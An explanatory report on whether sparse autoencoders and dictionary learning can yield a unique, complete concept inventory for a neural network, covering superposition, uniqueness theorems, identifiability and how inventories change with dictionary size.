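# What counts as a correct concept inventory for a neural network

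## Features, dictionaries and what a correct inventory would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights that are adjusted during training. Nobody specifies the concepts the network will use, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. They may find, for example, that a language model carries information about whether a text is in French or whether a quotation is still open. A concept inventory is a list of such items, proposed as the account of what a network represents. Inventories for a single network can run to millions of entries, and two inventories for the same network often disagree. Perhaps better methods would lead to one correct list, or perhaps every list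 partly reflects the choices of whoever made it, in which case "correct" needs another meaning.

### From neurons to directions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 768 entries. An activation is an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in this space is an arrow of length one, and its dot product with the activation (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how strongly the activation points that way.

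Each layer also contains a block of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output is one entry of the block's activation, so each neuron has its own axis.

The easiest inventory would list one concept per neuron. Some neurons fit this scheme. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond cleanly to curves. But another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The residual stream, the vector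 that passes between layers, has no neurons to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no operation there singles out the axes, so rotating them and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the computation unchanged.

If concepts do not lie along the axes, they may lie along other directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues split into two claims. Decomposability is the claim that one can describe an activation in terms of features that make sense independently of each other. Linearity is the claim that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

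The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, but some language models provide a counterexample by arranging the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that nobody can refute this version, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. They propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer, on a named dataset. One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the activations of a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against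 "your stone" reached 99%. Someone whose list contained only the two colours would have concluded that the network encoded the board badly.

### Superposition

A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly has to represent many more features than that. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. It is possible because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

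Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

Five unit directions spaced evenly around a circle can represent five features, as long as features that aren't neighbours are rarely active together. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The 0.31 is interference, a signal for features that are absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every dot product and applying ReLU leaves only the first feature, at 0.69 instead of 1.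 But if two features that aren't neighbours are both active at strength 1, each has a dot product of 0.19, while the absent feature between them has 0.62, so the same procedure deletes both active features and keeps the absent one.

In these small networks the experimenters supplied the features, so superposition is, as Elhage and colleagues put it, the "ground truth" of the model. Nobody has that ground truth for a trained language model, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they are rotated away from the axes. Bricken and colleagues give a simpler case, with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features that never occur together,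 each predicting a different next token. If the neuron is on for one feature, the model must guess among three tokens in the other three quarters of cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training that lowers the loss will therefore make this neuron polysemantic even though nothing overlaps.

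### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features in superposition, a researcher who has only the activations must find both the directions and their strengths. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define it by an encoder, a decoder and a loss. With slightly simplified symbols:

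- encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Df + c
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

Here x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and training sets all four. Each column of D is a direction in activation space. A latent is one such direction together with the encoder's rule for when it is active, and f, the sparse code, lists how active every latent is. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the researcher sets its weight λ. The researcher also fixes the number of latents, the dictionary size, before training starts. (A TopK SAE enforces sparsity differently: it keeps the k most active latents and sets the others to zero.)

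In a small example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, the offsets are zero, and S is the sum of the entries of f. For the activation x = (2, 0.2), the dot products with the three directions are 2, −1.04 and −1.36. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so f = (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (2, 0). The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04.

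An encoder with other weights could produce the code (2.15, 0.25, 0). This code rebuilds the activation exactly but uses two latents, which raises S from 2 to 2.4. The one-latent code has the lower loss when λ = 0.2 (0.44 against 0.48), but the two-latent code has the lower loss when λ = 0.05 (0.12 against 0.14). So whether this activation "contains" a little of the second latent depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

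Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. They chose SAEs over more powerful methods partly because those methods might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot read.

### Three meanings of "feature"

So far this report has used "feature" without defining it, but the word's meaning varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of internal object that are called features: single neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and components of circuits. The paper attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Three different ideas of what makes something a feature underlie that disagreement.

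Under the most demanding definition, a feature is a primitive of the algorithm the network implements, much as a variable is a primitive of a computer program. An inventory of features would then resemble the source code an engineer reconstructs from a compiled program. But several algorithms may describe the same network equally well, and the best one may be impossible for anyone to understand.

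In everyday research, "feature" usually has the looser meaning of a salient property of the input that the network represents and a researcher can manipulate. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They warn that finding a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

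Theoretical work often assumes a set of features without defining what counts as one. In the pentagon experiment, the features were the five input numbers, with no discussion of what made them features. When Elhage and colleagues tried to define "feature" for real networks, they considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, "any property humans understand", excludes properties that a network has learned but people have not discovered. They settled loosely on the third, properties that would reliably get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

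An SAE finds directions that reconstruct activations sparsely, which does not settle which of these ideas is right. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. It therefore helps to use "latent" for an entry in a learned dictionary and "feature" for whatever the network itself represents. Any claim that a latent corresponds to a feature then needs evidence.

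### Carrier and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, the thing outside that it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. The earlier essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples of both uses from a single well-known paper on vision networks. In that paper, weights connect features to each other, so features are inside the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features", so features are in the picture.

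An inventory can be right about a concept's vehicle and wrong about its content. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The vehicle is precise, with one direction and one rule, but the content is less so. The latent missed several instances of the prefix "al-", which a different latent covered, and where the model split an Arabic character into two tokens, it was typically active only on the second. An inventory could list it as "Arabic script" or as "end of an Arabic character, except in certain prefixes", and activation statistics alone will not settle which is correct. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers have long argued over what settles such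 questions, for instance what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things.

### What a canonical list would have to be

Leask and colleagues call the ideal inventory a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if no other set would do equally well, complete if it leaves out nothing that the network represents, and atomic if none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. "Red apple" does not belong in an atomic set if the network builds that concept out of "red" and "apple". Researchers once hoped that neurons, or the attention heads that move information between tokens, would meet this standard. When polysemanticity undermined that hope, many turned to the latents of SAEs instead.

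Researchers want a complete list of features partly because a person or a program could go through it. Nobody can examine all possible activations one by one, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The larger motive is safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, which tests on examples cannot establish. If researchers could enumerate every feature, they might show that certain mechanisms are absent, and might also find dangers they had not thought to look for. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes a complete set of features as something "to enumerate over" in support of claims such as "a model will never lie", and calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Smith, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts the view of networks that this strategy assumes.

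The strategy depends on all three conditions. A harmful feature could be missing from an incomplete list or be part of a compound entry with a harmless label. If two equally good lists exist, a researcher who has found every item on one of them harmless still has to explain why the other does not matter.

### Discovered or drawn up

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They called themselves agnostic, but they also conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited size would return "some idealized set of features". On that view, the list exists before anyone looks, and disagreement between dictionaries is error that better methods will remove. Williams and colleagues lean towards the opposite view. They question the assumption of a "One True Decomposition" and would judge a decomposition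 by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, which can favour different lists for different purposes. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. The answer may also differ between parts of a list. Researchers using any competent method might find that a network represents Arabic script, but the number of entries for it could still depend on the dictionary size, because a broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary (feature splitting).

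## When only one sparse dictionary fits the data

Mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions only one sparse dictionary can fit a set of data. These proofs concern dictionary learning, a problem that predates today's language models and that SAEs solve approximately. They are the mathematical counterpart of the hope that better methods will converge on one list. When the conditions hold, two dictionaries that disagree cannot both be right, but otherwise both may fit the data equally well.

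### One active entry, or two

Without a limit on the number of active entries, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions never gives a unique code. Three directions in a plane, such as the earlier (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), are always linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, is the zero vector. Here 1.2 times the first plus the second plus the third gives (0, 0), so adding any multiple of (1.2, 1, 1) to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, the codes (2, 0, 0), (3.2, 1, 1) and (0.8, −1, −1) all rebuild the activation (2, 0). The directions aren't unique either, because any three directions that do not all lie on one line can rebuild every point in the plane.

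Suppose only one of the dictionary's three entries is active at a time. The activations then lie on three lines through the origin. Any other dictionary that fits them with three entries, using one at a time, must have an entry along each line, so it can differ only in the order, sign and scale of its entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, show that in this simple case three activations, one from each line, are enough to determine the dictionary up to those differences. No single entry can produce two of these activations, because they are not multiples of each other.

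With two entries active at a time, the uniqueness is lost. The activation (2, 0.2) is 2.15 times the first direction plus 0.25 times the second, and also 1.85 times the first minus 0.25 times the third. Many SAEs forbid negative strengths, which rules out the second code but still leaves the dictionary undetermined. Any three directions that surround the origin cut the plane into three wedges, and every point in a wedge is a sum, with positive strengths, of the two directions at its edges. Sparsity and exact reconstruction therefore don't favor the original three. If all three entries may be active together, even someone who knows the dictionary may be unable to recover the strengths. Shi and colleagues point out that three evenly spaced directions in a plane sum to zero, so an activation with all three at equal strength is identical to one with none.

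### Spark

The spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent, separates these cases. In the plane example, any two directions are independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. If at most k entries may be active at once, codes are unique when the spark exceeds 2k.

The factor of two comes from comparing two codes. If two different codes, each with at most k active entries, rebuild the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and rebuilds the zero vector. This means that some set of 2k or fewer dictionary entries is linearly dependent, which is impossible if the spark is above 2k. Conversely, if 2k or fewer dictionary entries are dependent, splitting the dependency in half gives two codes for one activation. In the plane example, the spark is 3, which is greater than 2 but not 4, so codes are guaranteed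 to be unique with one active entry but not with two.

In a space of n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. Directions drawn at random almost surely reach that maximum. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, a random dictionary with more than 768 entries would have a spark of 769 and permit up to 384 active entries. A trained dictionary is not random, so its spark has to be computed, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note is NP-hard in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. No efficient method is known for large dictionaries, so researchers rely on substitutes. The simplest is coherence, the largest overlap between any two entries. According to Shi and colleagues, when entries far outnumber dimensions, coherence can certify only codes with at most on the order of √n active entries. For 768 dimensions that is about 28,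 fewer than many SAEs use.

### The uniqueness theorem

The spark condition makes the codes unique for a known dictionary. An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well, and Hillar and Sommer prove that enough data can settle both. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt their theorem to SAEs. For a dictionary with d entries, write (d choose k) for the number of ways to select k of them. The theorem provides a list of k × (d choose k)² sparse codes, each with k active entries. Take any dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k and compute the activations that these codes produce. Anyone who rebuilds all of these activations exactly, with d entries and at most k active at a time, must arrive at the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and scale of the entries. (Song and colleagues require the spark condition of both dictionaries. In the original theorem only the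 true one has to satisfy it.)

The proof is a counting argument. A code's support is the set of dictionary entries it uses. The list contains k × (d choose k) codes for every possible support. A rival dictionary has only (d choose k) supports, so among the activations that share a support in the original dictionary, at least k must also share one in the rival. Those k activations span a k-dimensional subspace, so both supports must span it too. Hillar and Sommer then prove that if every original support has a rival support spanning the same subspace, the individual dictionary entries must also match.

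With 16 entries and three active, there are 560 supports, so the list contains 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. Song and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a language model. With 64 latents active, the formula gives about 10³⁶³ codes, whereas the training data came from 500 million tokens.

These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer show that if the strengths are random, a much smaller number is enough: k + 1 samples per support, or 2,240 in total for the small example. If the supports are random as well, 44,800 samples give a unique answer with a probability of at least 95%. They also say that the count in their main theorem could be improved. For the larger SAE, even k + 1 samples per support would mean about 10¹⁸² samples, so the theorem cannot guarantee uniqueness there, though this does not imply that a second dictionary fits.

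All of this assumes that the researcher knows d and k. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version in which both may vary. They assume that a network builds its activations from M features with at most K active, and that every combination of K features occurs with richly varying strengths. They also require the true dictionary and its rivals to satisfy a condition that keeps sparse codes recoverable. Then an exact rival of any size must use at least K active entries on some input, because K freely varying strengths fill a K-dimensional subspace, which finitely many smaller subspaces cannot cover. A rival with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K of them on some input. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries with K or more active entries. It also does not show that such features exist, and Peng and colleagues concede that one could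 take a conclusion this strong as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

### Whether training finds the unique dictionary

Even when only one dictionary fits the data, it can be hard to find. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions. They generated 50,000 activations, each the sum of three randomly chosen directions with random strengths. This sample size is far below 940,800 but above the 44,800 that suffice for random supports, so the data very probably had a single solution. To score an SAE, they found the best one-to-one pairing of its latents with the true directions and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. A TopK SAE with the correct k scored 0.97, while a standard SAE, which penalises the total strength of the code, scored 0.63.

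The standard SAE's lower score is little better than an unrelated dictionary would get. In eight dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 16 random ones typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.68, and one-to-one pairing lowers the average somewhat.

Song and colleagues attribute the TopK SAE's success to how closely it meets the theorem's assumptions. It has exactly the right number of active latents, and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. If the encoder also recovers each original code from its reconstruction, the spark condition follows, but training may not produce such an encoder.

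A TopK SAE did much worse when Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some far more common than others. The spark condition held almost surely, yet the SAE scored 0.479. They also trained an ordered SAE, in which the first latents must reconstruct as much as possible before later ones contribute. It scored 0.814, with less than a third of the reconstruction error. They used 100,000 activations, far fewer than the 452 million needed for k + 1 per support, so a dictionary can be largely recoverable even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

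In both tests, the SAE had as many latents as there were true directions. When Song and colleagues gave a TopK SAE 160 latents for 80 true directions, it scored 0.95 against the truth, but separately trained SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. The first score counts only the 80 best latents, while the second includes the surplus ones, which have no definite direction to converge on. With 80 latents for 800 directions, the scores were 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between SAEs. When some groups of directions were more common than others, a group that appeared twice as often received about 2.6 times as many latents, and the SAE recovered that group's directions better.

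In these tests, runs agreed with each other less than they agreed with the truth, and Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. That bound is not dependable, because the ordinary TopK SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained agreed with each other at 0.572, more than they agreed with the true directions. On real activations, where nobody knows the true directions, researchers can compute only the first of these two scores, agreement between runs.

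### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define identifiability as agreement between training runs. An SAE is nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes. They regard this as a minimum requirement. If two runs find different concepts, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right.

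Their first theorem shows that the same dictionary can give different codes for the same activation. It uses two pairs of directions in one plane, for example (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times each direction in the first pair added together, and it is also the sum of the second pair. Both codes have two active entries, so the limit in a TopK SAE with k = 2 allows either one, and two researchers with identical dictionaries could list different concepts as present. A penalty on total strength would favour the second code, which has a total of 2 against 2.8. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn anything similar.

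What goes wrong in the example is that entries from different supports overlap too much. The restricted isometry property excludes this. It requires that rebuilding a sparse code z roughly preserves its length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary and δ measures the distortion. In the example, weighting the four directions by 1.4, 1.4, −1 and −1 gives the zero vector, so the left-hand inequality fails for every δ below 1. Verifying the property for a whole dictionary would mean examining every possible support, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for the combined entries of any two supports that occur in the data. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property, and unlike the full version, it can be estimated from samples.

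Their main theorem applies to two SAEs that both satisfy this condition and reconstruct every activation with small error. It requires the supports to vary enough that, for every latent, some pair of activations shares only that latent. It also requires the strengths to vary in all directions. Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and their codes agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that shrinks to zero along with the reconstruction error. The proof treats each support as a flat patch that approximates part of the data. When the errors are small, every patch of one SAE must lie close to a patch of the other, and where two patches meet in a single line, that line identifies a latent in both. When Nelson and colleagues rewrote the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it.

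The theorem's error threshold is very strict. With 40 active latents and activations of length 1, errors must be shorter than 0.01 even if the other constants in the formula are as favourable as possible. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had a mean squared error of 0.148, or a typical error length of about 0.38.

They also modified the TopK SAE. First they allowed negative strengths, so that one latent could replace two that point in opposite directions. Then they added a penalty for violating the isometry condition and called the result an identifiable SAE (iSAE). Finally they replaced the encoder's single step with five, because a nearly linear encoder may be unable to compute the right code even from the right dictionary. The table gives the average overlap between two runs' active latents on the same activation, which is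 the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The artificial data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. DINOv2 is an image model.

| SAE in Nelson and colleagues | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| with negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| with isometry penalty as well (iSAE) | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
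| with five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On the artificial data, the full modification removed nearly all disagreement. Some of the gain came because half of the true strengths were negative, and the ordinary TopK SAE could not represent them directly. In the second row, the dictionaries agreed at 0.935, but the codes from the SAEs' own encoders overlapped much less. A slower solver using the same dictionaries produced codes with an overlap of 0.914, almost double that of the encoders' codes.

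On the real models, the five-step encoder made agreement worse, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error in both cases. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution, but they also mention that 4,096 latents may be too few to represent the activations.

### What the best dictionary looks like

Suppose training did reach the best solution. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out what that solution would look like without assuming that any true dictionary produced the data. Dorrell takes the usual loss, squared error plus a penalty on total activation strength, and studies which dictionaries no small change can improve. One consequence is that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only while another is active.

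Dorrell's example is "labrador" and "dog". Suppose a network represents them along perpendicular directions and every labrador activates both at strength 1. If two latents copy these features, their strengths on a labrador add up to 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activation exactly with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The loss therefore favours a labrador latent that already includes "dog", alongside a dog latent that stays silent for labradors. Researchers call this absorption. Feature splitting also reduces the total strength, by replacing the broad latent with one for each breed. In both cases, every training run could produce the same dictionary, and it would still misrepresent the network, whose own "dog" feature is active for all dogs.

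Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it on the kind of text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active on so much of the French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. These results fit the theory, but passing the test doesn't show that a dictionary is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

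Peng and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a sufficiently large dictionary can recover both the broad and the narrow feature in a hierarchy. The two results rest on different measures of sparsity. Dorrell's loss penalizes total activation strength, so it penalizes using two latents for a labrador more than using one. Peng and colleagues only limit the number of active latents, so a second latent adds no penalty if it fits within the limit. Whether an ideal dictionary lists "dog" as a concept that includes labradors therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines sparsity.

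The results for very wide dictionaries differ for another reason. In Dorrell's analysis, a dictionary of unlimited width ends up with one latent for every ray of data, so each activation needs only one latent. The theorem of Peng and colleagues rules this out only because it assumes endlessly varied feature strengths. No finite dataset satisfies that assumption if two or more features can be active together.

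None of these methods can separate features that always occur together. If two features are always active at equal strength, the data contain only the sum of their directions, and countless other pairs of directions have the same sum. If their strengths vary separately, the data determine the plane that the two directions span but not the directions within it. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk, who could use one word for both until they saw a tree alone. Nelson and colleagues exclude such pairs by assumption. Better optimisation cannot separate them because the activations lack the necessary information. Other data or an experiment on the network might supply it.

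### Where real activations depart from the theorems

Several of the assumptions are false for language models. SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly, and on Pythia-160M the errors are far larger than the theorem of Nelson and colleagues allows. Not every combination of features occurs, either. Any text about a labrador is also about a dog, and many features are so rare that most of their combinations will never appear in any training set. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on curves instead of single directions.

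Latents also vary in how sparse they are. Dorrell cites findings on Gemma 2, a Google language model, in which some latents were active on 10 to 50% of inputs. Shi and colleagues review an analysis in which even the best possible sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Latents active on 10% or more of inputs don't meet that condition.

The latents in Gemma 2 came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Dorrell explains each pair as two halves of one quantity that is active more than half the time, which an SAE without negative strengths has to split between two latents. Two exactly opposite directions are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with such a pair has a spark of 2 and fails the spark condition even for k = 1.

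## How the inventory changes with dictionary size

Researchers noticed early on that larger dictionaries give different inventories. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023, with 512 latents, one latent was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Of the three, one was active mainly on letters in base64 strings and another mainly on digits. The third was active on base64 that encoded ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only after decoding the strings.

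The split between letters and digits matched a difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token can't follow another. Accordingly, the digit latent supported further digits much less than the letter latent did.

Larger dictionaries can also contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues recount that a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

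Both observations are compatible with a fixed list of features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) assume that a layer has some appropriate number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents than that leaves concepts out or mixes them, and one with more has latents that are never active or that duplicate each other. If so, a researcher could enlarge the dictionary until duplicates appeared, then stop. But adding latents can lower the training loss even when there are no features left to find.

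### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the six features have perpendicular directions of length one, and a blue square activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each feature, and it then rebuilds every coloured shape exactly with two active latents and a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape. Its "blue square" latent rebuilds the activation exactly at a strength of √2, about 1.41, as the combined labrador latent did in the previous section.

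Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so only sparsity separates them. The dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, is sparser than the one with separate latents for colour and shape, whether sparsity is measured by the number of active latents (1 against 2) or the sum of their strengths (1.41 against 2). The loss is therefore lower when colour and shape are joined, even though they are independent, unlike labrador and dog, where the first implies the second. A criterion that also penalises choosing from a longer list of latents may rank the dictionaries differently.

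Adding even one latent, for "blue square", to a dictionary of the six features lowers the average total strength from 2 to about 1.93 if all nine combinations are equally common. The "blue" latent then does not activate on blue squares. The incentive to combine features grows with a third attribute. Adding three sizes would give either nine features with three active at once, or 27 combined latents with one active at once.

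### Where splitting stops

The same saving explains the limit that Dorrell derives for very wide dictionaries, which is one latent for every ray of data (all the data points in one direction from the offset). As long as the dictionary has room for another latent, one along the sum of two others can replace them at a lower total strength. The colour example has nine rays, so a tenth latent would add nothing. But if the strength of the colour varied separately from that of the shape, as with pale and vivid blue, the blue squares would fill a wedge containing as many rays as there were different examples, and latents would keep splitting.

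The penalty can end the process sooner. In Dorrell's version of the loss, where total strength has a weight of 2λ, no new latent can lower the loss once every reconstruction error has a length of at most λ. A 30-latent dictionary trained on points arranged in a cross used only four latents, one for each arm. The stopping condition depends on λ and on how the data are spread out, but does not include the number of features in the network.

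Shi and colleagues review a more extreme case from Makelov and colleagues. The data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with no finer structure inside either cloud, so the process that generated the data had two features. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight up to about 7.

Trained SAEs do not always reach the solutions that these arguments describe. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with a known dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary, and none merged its entries as the theory predicts. We therefore have to measure what larger dictionaries add in practice.

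### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. The table shows five of them.

| Dictionary size | Average number of active latents | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

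The error falls with every doubling of the dictionary size, by 18% at first and 6% at the end, and never levels off.

Leask and colleagues tested what the additional latents contribute by moving individual latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. They added each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary on its own to the 768-latent dictionary and recorded the change in error. The error tended to fall if the added latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent already there was below 0.7. Above 0.7 it tended to rise, because the smaller SAE was now representing the same information twice. They call latents below this threshold novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents.

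One novel latent in the larger dictionary was active on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 were novel. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

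Reconstruction latents have to replace old latents, so Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. In some groups, two new latents replaced one old latent, which is feature splitting. In others, a new latent resembled several old ones, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". They could move gradually from one dictionary to the next, through four doublings in size, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest.

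Chance differences between training runs do not explain the novel latents. When two dictionaries had the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart above 0.7 in the other. Some of the added latents are also useful. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on board-game models, where researchers know which board properties to look for. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents captured these properties better than dictionaries with 4,096, even though the two sizes did not differ on the usual scores.

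Leask and colleagues therefore conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete. The division of latents into two kinds is less certain. Shi and colleagues object that similarities vary continuously and that the threshold falls in the middle of them. The threshold also had to change to 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. A lower error also doesn't prove that a novel latent corresponds to a feature, since 1,000 random latents can have a lower error than two latents on data with only two features.

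### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE, an SAE that reconstructs the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a network's activations. They trained it on the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and gave it 2,304 meta-latents. With about four meta-latents active per direction, it explained 55.47% of the variance in those directions.

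Many of the decompositions are easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, more surprisingly, Californian cities.

In a matching test, the language model GPT-4o-mini used the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to choose the latent's own description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

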